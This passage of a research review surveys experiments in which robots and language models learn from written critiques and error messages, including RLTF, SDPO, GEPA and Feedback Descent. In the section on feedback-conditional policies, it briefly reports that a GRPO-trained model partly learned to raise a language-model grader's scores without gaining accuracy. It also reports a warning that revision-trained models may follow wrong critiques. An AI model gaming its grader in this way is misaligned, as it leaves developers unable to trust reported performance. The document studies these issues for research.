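In simulated runs, the researchers also gave the agent the true label of every square it visited, which is perfect process-level feedback but purely evaluative. After one round, the agent that learned from instructed comments was ahead, because people could direct it to squares it hadn't visited. After four rounds, the agent that learned from true labels was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true labels led to the exact path in 25.0% of runs, almost the same as the comments,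 even though about 30% of the labels GPT-4o derived from the comments were wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how many preferences one comment replaces, because it compared results after a fixed number of interactions and didn't continue until preferences had produced equally good results. Two further tests, which did not involve the 26 participants, had a similar design. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. Ten human comments raised its reward by 40%, while its reward with ten preferences was far lower. In the other, the agent had to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded with ten comments but made no meaningful progress with ten preferences.

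An agent that learned from the true reward on the cube got stuck with three of the five squares correct, at both learning rates the researchers tried. A person who saw this could say which corner was still the wrong colour. This is a rare case of human comments working better than an accurate numerical reward, though it is only one small puzzle.

Comparing methods by the number of interactions also favours comments, because typing 17 words takes longer than choosing between two routes. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) measured time as well, in a study of people teaching a real robot. Participants made comparative remarks, which let them single out a particular aspect of the robot's behaviour. These remarks gave better results than preferences and used people's time more efficiently, and most participants favoured them.

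Written comments also have the advantage that better models can reinterpret them later. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the original grid comments to GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-4o, the agent's error fell by a further 23%. With another model, Sonar-reasoning, it fell by 30%.

### Correcting a robot as it works

Someone watching a robot can speak up the moment it goes wrong, whereas someone who comments after an attempt has to identify that moment. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a two-armed robot that can learn from such interruptions. Every four seconds, its high-level policy uses camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the instruction into movement.

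When the robot makes a mistake, a person says "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left". This correction replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the robot carries it out. The system also stores the correction with the camera images from around that time, including the two seconds before the interruption. The researchers later train the high-level policy on these records by imitation, without a reward, so that it gives the same correction itself in similar situations.

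Shi and colleagues tested three tasks: packing three objects into a small plastic bag, filling a bag with trail mix, and wiping sweets off a plate. Operators with no background in robotics or computer science gave 2,028 corrections for the first task, 292 for the second and 348 for the third. Live corrections raised success rates at different stages of the tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After training on the corrections, the robot working alone kept most of the improvement, with success rates 15 to 45 points higher than the original robot's.

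Each of these success rates comes from only 20 trials, so a gain of 20 percentage points means four more successes. The pattern is still fairly convincing because it appears in all three tasks. But the original robot had no extra training, so the experiment doesn't show whether an hour of spoken corrections helps more than another hour of demonstrations. The corrections also depended on a low-level policy that had already learned to follow commands by training on many demonstrations, 1,170 for the bag task alone. Telling a robot to rotate its gripper doesn't help if it can't do so reliably. Even with a person correcting it live, the robot often failed, and Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress would have to come from the low-level policy.

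*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) measured how many messages people needed to teach a robot a task. The 35 users, who were not engineers or researchers, typed into a chat window next to a simulated robot. A language model responded to each message by writing a reward function in code, and a planner immediately moved the robot to maximise that reward. Users watched the result and commented on it, up to seven times, then recorded whether they considered the task done.

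The researchers took 299 successful conversations and trained the model to predict how each one continued, including what the user would say next. When a new message arrives, the model writes eight possible continuations. The system chooses the one that succeeds in the fewest turns and runs the first piece of code in it. A simpler version learned to produce the final, successful code directly.

In blind tests on 27 tasks that were not in the training data, users got these results:

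| Model | Success rate | Success with the first message | Success after further messages | Messages per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| Trained on final code only | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
| Trained on whole conversations | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

The model that learned from whole conversations was less successful at first but made better use of comments. The researchers describe the fall from 2.4 to 1.9 as a reduction in corrections, but the count includes the user's original request, so actual corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9 per successful task. The average also leaves out failed conversations, which are usually the longest, so the rise in the success rate is probably more important.

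Some users were much better teachers than others. Liang and colleagues labelled the conversations of the ten best and had the trained model always respond as though it were talking to one of them. Without the labels, the success rate on new tasks fell by 10.5 percentage points in a test on two of the robots. Training only on the ten best teachers' conversations was even worse, probably because those teachers had covered just 11 of the training tasks. A second round of data collection and training did not improve results further.

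### Changing what the robot pays attention to

"Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" corrects one movement, but it also suggests a rule about liquids and electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes a system called FLEX that tries to learn the rule. It represents the reward as a weighted sum:

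R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature of the robot's path, such as its distance from the laptop, and each θ is a weight for how much that feature matters. FLEX uses comments to choose the features and uses demonstrations to set the weights. This makes sense because you can't tell from a demonstration whether the person cares about the laptop, all electronics or something else nearby.

After each comment, a language model edits the list of features in three stages. It adds any that are missing (such as distance from the laptop), generalises any that are too narrow (to distance from any electronic device, for example) and removes any that no longer seem relevant (such as distance from a wooden bowl). In simulations with a robot arm, FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections. The other systems tested needed more corrections and got worse as these accumulated, partly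 because they collected irrelevant features.

Twelve people then tried FLEX and two rival systems, typing five corrections for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than either rival at understanding their intent. FLEX also had the highest average rating for task performance, though its lead was significant only over the rival that could add features but not remove or generalise them. The participants watched a simulated arm for safety, since some of the rivals made it move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the five corrections.

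Both competing methods also used verbal corrections, so the study compares ways of interpreting comments. The researchers chose the participants' preferences in advance, and a language model can easily guess preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX handles unusual personal preferences less well. It also does not use what a comment implies about the weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect if distance from the laptop is already on the list.

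### Teachers who could see the answer

The studies differ in what the teachers knew and in whether the researchers also tried feedback without words:

| Study | Teachers | What showed them the right behaviour | Wordless human feedback tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | 148 online participants | the value of every object | none |
| Chen and colleagues, programs | hired annotators | tests for each program | corrected programs |
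| Chen and colleagues, summaries | hired annotators | their own judgement | rewritten summaries, preferences |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | 26 people, mostly students | the correct path | preferences |
| Shi and colleagues | trained operators | their own judgement | no extra demonstrations |
| Liang and colleagues | 35 non-experts | their own judgement | none |
| FLEX | 12 participants | a correct trajectory | none |

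In four of the seven rows, the teacher had the answer or a way to check it, unlike the office worker with the stuck laptop order. This makes the experiments easier to score, but it also makes feedback much easier to give. A teacher who can see the correct path is unlikely to be consistently wrong about where the agent should go, so the theory's assumption of unbiased feedback is almost guaranteed to hold.

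Some of the teachers were also more skilled, or more carefully supervised, than ordinary users. The operators who corrected the two-armed robot had also recorded its demonstrations, so they knew which commands it could follow. Chen and colleagues checked every programming critique by hand and kept only those whose author had also fixed the program with small changes. They started with about 321 failed tasks and ended with 195 usable examples.

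Having few participants mainly weakens claims about people in general. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had 51 runs with instructed comments, but each participant contributed several, and runs by the same person are not independent. Their statistical tests may therefore make the advantage over preferences look more certain than it is. The difference between 25.5% and zero is still hard to dismiss, at least for that grid and those instructions.

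The tasks were also short. A round of the shape-collecting game lasted eight seconds, the grid task took ten steps, and the bag-packing demonstrations lasted 40 to 100 seconds, so nobody had to search through hundreds of actions for the one that caused a failure an hour later. The programming annotators could choose which of the model's failed programs to critique, and were told to pick one that looked easy to fix. Longer attempts are likely to contain several faults, and Chen and colleagues found that their refiner succeeded less often the more bugs a critique mentioned.

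## Training experiments in which a model wrote the critiques

People can comment on a few thousand attempts, but a reinforcement learning run can produce hundreds of thousands. Each training step in the main experiments of Song and colleagues used 256 attempts, so a run of 1,000 steps could require about a quarter of a million critiques. For this reason, in most training experiments a language model writes the critiques or software supplies error messages. The attempts are also simpler than a web agent's, and most consist of a single written answer, such as the solution to a puzzle or a short program.

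### Better second attempts, unchanged first attempts

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on critiques from Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many weights. The small model answers a problem, reads a critique of up to 200 words and answers again. Standard reinforcement learning over both turns maximises the expected total

r₀ + r₁

where r₀ is the reward for the first answer and r₁ the reward for the second. This total can rise through r₁ alone.

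Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about five islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth. After GRPO training over two attempts, the model's second answer was right 63.6% of the time and its first answer 35.2%. Ordinary GRPO, with one attempt and no critiques, reached 37.3%. On Shortest Path, where the model looks for a route through a small grid, the second answer reached 83.6%, while the first reached only 38.4%, level with ordinary GRPO.

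The two answers respond to different prompts, and only the second prompt contains a critique. The objective does not require a skill learned with the critique in the prompt to carry over to the prompt without it. Song and colleagues point out that the objective would still make sense if every critique were meaningless filler. The model might then learn to ignore the critiques.

### Two ways to keep the lesson

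Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) keeps the training over two attempts and adds a second term to the objective. The researchers tried two versions of this term.

The first is self-distillation:

1. The model answers the same problem eight times.
2. The critic comments on the answers.
3. The model revises each answer with its critique in view.
4. Training changes how likely the model is to give the revised answer when it sees only the original problem.

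For each revised answer y₁ to a problem x₀, the added term contributes

(R(y₁) − b₀) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

to the gradient. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make y₁ more likely without a critique. R(y₁) is the reward for the revised answer, and b₀ is the average reward of the first attempts.

With b₀ as the baseline, training continues even when the critiques make every revised answer correct. Song and colleagues also considered comparing each revised answer with its first draft, but this could make the updates noisier.

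Their tests on Knights and Knaves and on maths supported the choice of baseline and the decision to leave out the reweighting that would remove all bias. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, a typical token's probability differed by only about 14% with and without the critique, but over a whole answer this compounded to a factor of around 10⁶². Reweighting made training unstable even when the size of the weights was limited. Training only on correct revisions, as Chen and colleagues did in ILF, was stable but less effective, because wrong revisions contribute nothing.

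In the second version, the model learns to predict the critique of its own answer. Training maximises

(r₀ + r₁) − 0.2 × L

where L is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the critic's actual words, given the problem and the answer. L is large when the critique surprises the model. Training treats the answer as fixed when it computes L, so the model can't reduce the penalty by writing answers that are easy to criticise.

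Learning to predict critiques should improve the answers because a model that can predict the comment "you assumed that Avery tells the truth without proving it" must in some way represent that the assumption is unsupported. The trained model can also criticise and revise its own work without an outside critic. On both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 (500 competition problems), self-criticism helped this model more than it helped models trained with rewards alone, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

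### Large gains on puzzles, small gains in maths

The table shows scores for the first answer, without any critique. DAPO and DeepMath are two collections of maths problems used for training.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
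| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME24 (trained on DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

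The gains on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path are far too large to be chance, even with only 200 test puzzles each. But the same program generated the test puzzles and the 19,800 training puzzles, so these tests measure how well the model learned one narrow kind of problem. In maths, where the test problems came from other sources, the two methods beat ordinary GRPO by 2 to 8 points on MATH500. On AIME24, a rise from 5.8% to 8.8% amounts to about one more problem solved. Song and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to how closely the training and test problems match, and the writing results fit that explanation. On two writing benchmarks graded by language models, the model trained on LitBench stories improved much more on LitBench than on WritingBench, which also includes business and legal writing.

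Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that ordinary training over two attempts leaves the first answer unchanged. The task is to find the distance from each cell of a small grid to the nearest zero. GRPO with two attempts and critiques reached 95.0% on the first answer, against 12.5% for GRPO with one attempt, and the two special objectives added less than three points. Song and colleagues don't explain this result. GRPO with one attempt had little training signal at the start, because at a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only failures. Perhaps, while revising, the model eventually found a procedure that worked just as well from scratch. A developer could reasonably try GRPO with two attempts and critiques before adding the special objectives.

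Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They ran the test on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, with self-distillation and with ordinary two-attempt GRPO. Full critiques gave better first and second answers, except that first answers on Knights and Knaves under ordinary GRPO were about equally poor either way. Because the model, problems and training method were the same in each comparison, this is good evidence that a full critique is more useful than a bare verdict. It doesn't show which part of the critique helped, since a critique can point out the mistake or simply supply the solution.

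### Does the critic give away the answer?

Llama may have improved because the critic, a much larger model, told it the answers. The critic's prompt contains the problem and Llama's attempt but no reference solution. However, the critic can often solve problems like these without one.

The critiques in the published examples differ a lot in how much of the answer they reveal. In one example, Llama answers that a Shortest Path puzzle is impossible, and the critique lists every square on a valid route from start to finish, so Llama only has to translate the squares into "right, down, down, down". In a maths example, the critique corrects an addition and states the sum, 56,841, which is the final answer. But in a Knights and Knaves example, the critique points out circular reasoning and suggests testing assumptions for contradictions. Llama's revised answer is right even though the critique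 doesn't say who is lying.

So some of the critiques are demonstrations, and part of the gain is probably knowledge passing from a large model to a small one. The experiments didn't include a Llama trained directly on Qwen's solutions, so the results can't show whether a strong model helps more by writing critiques than by doing the task itself. The Shortest Path example does suggest that critiques have one advantage over reward alone. Under ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle, and the critiques helped it stop doing this.

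The objection matters less if the aim is to imitate an expert teacher, who also knows more than the learner, but it matters a great deal for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to criticise them.

### Learning without a stronger model

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) did not use a stronger teacher. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses two kinds of feedback: software test output, such as "division by zero" with a line number, and a correct answer from another of the model's attempts, if there is one.

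Llama in RLTF writes a new answer after reading a critique. In SDPO, the model rereads its old answer with the feedback in its prompt and works out how likely it would now be to write each token. The advantage of a token is

A = log [ π(token | problem, feedback, answer so far) / π(token | problem, answer so far) ]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.39. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same advantage. SDPO also calculates the advantage of tokens that the model could have written but didn't, so it can raise the probability of a specific replacement.

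In one example, the researchers asked a model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then gave it the feedback "Don't include n." When the model reread its answer with this feedback, its probabilities shifted mainly around the end of the range, where the answer had to change. The method turns a comment that doesn't mention any particular token into process-level feedback. It also takes little compute, because rereading an answer is much faster than writing another.

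The main test used 131 programming contest questions from LiveCodeBench and Qwen3-8B, another small open model. SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training the model on its own corrected programs, which is closer to ILF, gave 42.7%. However, the model seems to have trained on the same 131 questions, using half of each question's tests, while the final score used all of them. The result therefore shows how efficiently a model learns to solve given problems, but doesn't show that it does better on new ones.

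Hübotter and colleagues used separate test questions in science and in choosing the right software tool. In these tasks the environment marked answers only as right or wrong, so the model's own correct answers served as the feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but GRPO scored higher in biology with both models tested.

Two further experiments help to explain the programming result. In one, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same number as in GRPO. The model still beat GRPO, though by less than full SDPO. The richer feedback and the finer division of credit therefore both helped. The other experiment varied the feedback:

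| Feedback in the prompt when rereading | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A correct answer by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original answer | 44.5% |

With test output alone, the model reached about the same level as GRPO did after longer training. Most of SDPO's lead appeared only when the model could also see a correct answer, so error messages alone don't explain the lead. Repeating the original answer in the prompt made results worse, apparently because the model became more likely to stick to what it had written.

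Error messages were more clearly useful on problems the model almost never solved. The researchers picked LiveCodeBench questions that the model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 tries, and trained on one question at a time. GRPO can't start to learn here until an attempt succeeds. SDPO could learn from the test output of failed programs, and it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a running conversation with the model.

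SDPO depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. It outperformed GRPO by a wider margin on larger models, but only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

### A less favourable retest

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 maths problems with several of these methods, then tested it on eight sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions. Ordinary GRPO averaged 39.6%, and neither training to predict critiques (39.1%) nor SDPO (38.8%) improved on that. The differences are small, and Li and colleagues were comparing other people's methods with their own, which they presumably knew best how to tune. But the result is consistent with the modest gains in maths that Song and colleagues reported.

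Other ways of using critiques helped. Critique-GRPO, which has the model refine its answers with critiques, averaged 42.8%, and MulFeRL itself averaged 46.3%. MulFeRL requests a critique only when every attempt at a problem fails, which is when GRPO learns nothing, and the model then tries again with the critique. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the ones that fail. If all of them succeed, training contrasts them with the earlier failures. If all of them fail, the model can get more critiques, and training skips the problem if none of these works. A bad critique therefore can't affect the weights unless a checker has confirmed that the model made progress after reading it.

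Researchers also disagree about how SDPO affects reasoning. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as greater efficiency and show a GRPO answer that contains "Wait" 25 times and repeats itself without making progress. Li and colleagues suspect that training a model to imitate one that was given the feedback may remove useful doubt and self-correction. Feedback that identifies the mistake makes hesitation unnecessary, but a model without that feedback may need to hesitate. Neither set of results settles the question, and the answer may depend on whether long checking helps with the problems being solved.

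### From critiques to rewards for phrases

A critique can also guide training without the learner reading it. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned comments into rewards for particular phrases. They first asked GPT-4o to reason about an answer, write a critique and quote the good and bad phrases the critique referred to. In one summary of a Reddit post, GPT-4o marked "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "finding a good editor" as poor.

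The researchers then trained a smaller reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to produce such critiques and lists of phrases itself. During reinforcement learning with PPO, each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all other tokens get 0. The reward uses only the locations of the phrases, not the explanation in the critique.

The comparison was with PPO trained on a single score for each answer:

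| Task and measure | PPO with one score | Text2Grad | Text2Grad without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Programs: average success on four tests | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| General questions: AlpacaEval score | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

The gains are consistent but fairly small. For the last column, GPT-4o marked phrases directly, without reasoning or writing a critique first. In programming, the model trained this way did worse than PPO and even worse than the original model, which scored 61.1%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that natural-language explanations are essential. It seems safer to conclude only that GPT-4o labels phrases more accurately if it reasons first, since the learner receives only numbers in both cases.

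Their tests also show that more detailed feedback can be worse. When they labelled individual tokens throughout a summary, about 70% received a reward, including many verbs and function words with little bearing on quality. ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, well below PPO with a single score. The phrase method labelled about 30% of tokens. Even with that method, the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad on general questions.

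This study includes one of the few direct comparisons between human and model-written feedback. On the Reddit summaries, the phrase method scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L with human feedback and 0.291 with GPT-4o's, a negligible difference. Both scores beat PPO. This gives some reason to hope that results from experiments with model-written critiques will carry over to human feedback, but the comparison covers only one task, and overlap with a reference summary is a crude measure of quality.

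### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (by Luo and colleagues) trains a model on its own past answers, good and bad, with the comment each one received placed before the problem instead of after the answer. The model learns which kinds of answer receive which kinds of comment. To get a good answer, the user puts praise, such as "Correct and clear, with concise reasoning", before a new problem. The researchers call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

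In the ideal case, the probability of an answer o to a problem x, given a comment c, is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

where π₀ is the original model and p(c | x, o) is the chance that answer o would receive comment c. Suppose that the original model is right 20% of the time, and that the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Among praised answers, the proportion that are right is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. A model that has learned the link perfectly would be right that often when asked for a praiseworthy answer.

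The trained model learned the link between comments and answers. On MATH500 it was right 68.5% of the time when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt said that the answer was incoherent. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, the model included code in 74.3% of its answers. This approach can also improve the model's first attempt, not just its second, because the prompt can contain generic praise, which anyone can write before the model has answered.

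Learning from past answers alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five maths tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, while training on correct answers raised it to 30.4%. In a second stage, the model repeatedly wrote answers in response to praise, received new comments on them and trained on the results. This raised its average to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

GPT-5-nano, a small model, wrote all the comments and also supplied the scores for GRPO, which makes this an unusually fair comparison of comments and scores. The result was a tie, since a lead of 0.3 points means little when different training settings moved the feedback-conditional model between 32.8% and 38.7%. The experiment shows that a model can learn as well from comments as from scores, but it provides no evidence that comments work better.

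Verbal feedback seemed to offer some protection against over-optimisation. GRPO's scores from GPT-5-nano kept rising above those of the feedback-conditional model, but its accuracy did not, which suggests that GRPO was partly learning to get high scores from the grader. The feedback-conditional model had a similar problem when the praise in its prompts mentioned concision. Its answers grew shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers had to remove comments about length.

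The method also relies on scores more than its title suggests. The researchers used a correctness check to choose one right and one wrong answer per problem for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

GPT-5-nano wrote comments in two styles, one imitating a professional reviewer and the other a casual user. One casual comment was "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." In a test of the training settings, training on the casual comments gave 32.8% and training on the professional ones gave 35.3%. Vague remarks can therefore be useful in large numbers, at least if they are as reliable as GPT-5-nano's casual comments.

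### Good critiques that models don't use

All these methods rely on a model being able to act on a critique. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability without training the model. A model answered questions, received feedback on each wrong answer and tried again, up to ten times. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it did.

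The five Llama and Claude models tested improved quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On AIME 2024, even the best were 15 to 25 percentage points short. Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten attempts on four of the tasks. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its classifications.

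The strangest results came from multiple-choice tests, where the models often kept returning to one or two options even after being told they were wrong. On a test with four options, a model can find the answer by elimination after three different wrong guesses. Llama-4-Maverick solved about 86% of the questions on GPQA, a four-option science test, when told only that its answers were wrong, and 96.5% when given detailed feedback.

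Some of these failures may reflect inability rather than resistance, since a model that knows which step is wrong may still be unable to do it correctly. Jiang and colleagues found no link between the failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Making the model discard answers it had already tried helped, but didn't eliminate the failures. On two of the tasks, poor feedback accounted for between 25% and 31% of the remaining errors, even though the critic had the correct answer.

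The study tested models that are now old, and it measured only how they used feedback in their prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggested training as the most promising remedy, and the RLTF results indicate that it helps. Before training, a critique from Qwen3-235B raised Llama's success on Knights and Knaves only from 5.8% to 11.9%. Assuming right answers stayed right, critiques corrected about 6% of wrong answers before training and about 44% after GRPO over two attempts. On MATH500, the share rose from about a third to nearly half in the model that had also learned to predict critiques. Training over two attempts often did little for first answers, but it was quite good at teaching the model to use critiques.

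A model can also become too willing to accept criticism. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to revise their work in response to full critiques may learn to follow wrong ones. The risk is lower for puzzles and maths problems, because a checker gives no reward to a revision that follows bad advice. Stories, summaries and most office work have no such checker. Song and colleagues expect that developers who use real-world feedback, which can be noisy or subjective, will probably have to filter it first.

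## Experiments that change the prompt or memory and leave the model alone

Many developers can't train the model behind their agent, because the company that owns it doesn't release the weights. They can still change what the model reads. A language model can study a batch of failed attempts, work out what went wrong and rewrite the agent's prompt. A developer can also save people's comments and have the agent look them up when relevant. These methods usually need far fewer attempts than training does, and they work better than training on some tasks but bring no improvement on others.

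### Prompts that evolve

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method for rewriting prompts automatically. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA repeats these steps until it has used up a fixed number of attempts:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the developer's original.
2. The agent attempts three training tasks with that prompt.
3. A program scores each attempt and adds any explanation it can give in words, such as a compiler error.
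4. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new prompt meant to prevent the failures.
5. The agent tries the same three tasks again. If its score improves, the new prompt joins the pool, and the agent also tries it on a separate set of validation tasks.

For the agent that kept clicking the disabled Submit button, step 4 might add "If Submit is grey, look for an empty required field." When a system uses several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for summarising results, GEPA rewrites one at a time.

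The choice in step 1 is important because the simpler method, always rewriting the prompt with the best average score, soon gets stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead finds the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. So a prompt that is mediocre on average stays in the pool if it is the only one that works on address forms, and later prompts can build on it. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt.

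GEPA's finished prompts contain detailed instructions. One system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and its original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version has instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. It also includes an example: if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, search for the region.

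### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B both to do six tasks and to rewrite the prompts, and compared the results with GRPO training. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and in HoVer, it finds the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions about its output. In PUPA, it gets help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. The other two tasks are maths.

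| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | Attempts allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench maths | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks and by about 6 points on average. By the total budgets in the table, it used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" counts only the attempts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt.

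GRPO was also a fairly weak baseline here. It raised the model's score by one point on HotpotQA and lowered it slightly on IFBench. For most of the tests, Agrawal and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, although training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. They note that other researchers often give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. The results are good evidence that rewriting prompts works faster, but GRPO might have caught up in a longer run.

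No person wrote any of the feedback. For HotpotQA and HoVer, a program listed the articles the agent still had to find, a strong hint that GRPO never received. For PUPA, the program only split the score into two numbers, one for the quality of the answer and one for leaked private details. GEPA still gained 11 points on PUPA, so the useful criticism there must have come mostly from Qwen3-8B reading its own trajectories.

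GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation, which requires only scores. It needed between 79 and 737 training attempts to reach its best results, and only those attempts need comments. A person could plausibly write that many comments. Agrawal and colleagues suggested using human explanations this way but didn't test it.

Comments didn't guarantee good results. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, the original prompts averaged 53.0 over the six tasks. MIPROv2, which searches for good instructions and examples using only scores, raised the average to 58.7. TextGrad, an earlier method that revises the latest prompt in response to criticism, reached only 59.1 with almost the same feedback as GEPA. GEPA reached 65.2, so much of its lead apparently came from how it searched.

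A prompt developed for one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. A developer can't transfer weight changes between different companies' models in this way.

### Comparing two versions and saying why

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. It keeps the best version so far of a text, such as a prompt, a program or the formula of a molecule. A language model proposes a new version. An evaluator then compares the two, chooses one and explains in words why it is better and what to improve. The loop adds this explanation to a record whichever version wins, and the model reads the record before its next proposal.

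The most striking test was in drug design. The aim was to find molecules that bind strongly to a given protein and also resemble usable drugs. Each molecule's score was

s = −V − 10 × (1 − Q)

where V is the binding energy predicted by docking software (lower is better) and Q is a measure of drug-likeness between 0 and 1. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a blog post about the method, compares two molecules aimed at the same protein. One has V = −6.8 and Q = 0.824, which gives about 5.0. The other, the heart drug metoprolol, has V = −7.1 and Q = 0.714, which gives about 4.2. From the scores, a learner knows only that the first molecule did better. The written feedback also explains that it binds more weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach to the protein. An obvious next step is to add one.

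Chemistry software and databases supplied this feedback, again without a human critic. Lee and colleagues ran the method for 1,000 steps on each of six proteins, and also tried it with less feedback:

| What the model learned about earlier molecules | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full written feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule beat the old one | 8.17 |
| Nothing | 8.13 |
| Written feedback that belonged to other molecules | 7.81 |

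The verdict alone gave almost no benefit, and adding explanations raised the score by 1.74 points. The explanations helped on all six proteins, by between 0.4 and 4.8 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that the content of feedback matters, because the same model ran the search each time.

The method also beat REINVENT, a reinforcement learning system for designing molecules, which averaged 8.90. According to Stanford AI Lab, the method needed 3.8 times fewer runs of the docking software. For three of the six proteins, it found a molecule that scored higher than any of the 260,155 in a reference database. All these scores are computed, and nobody made the molecules.

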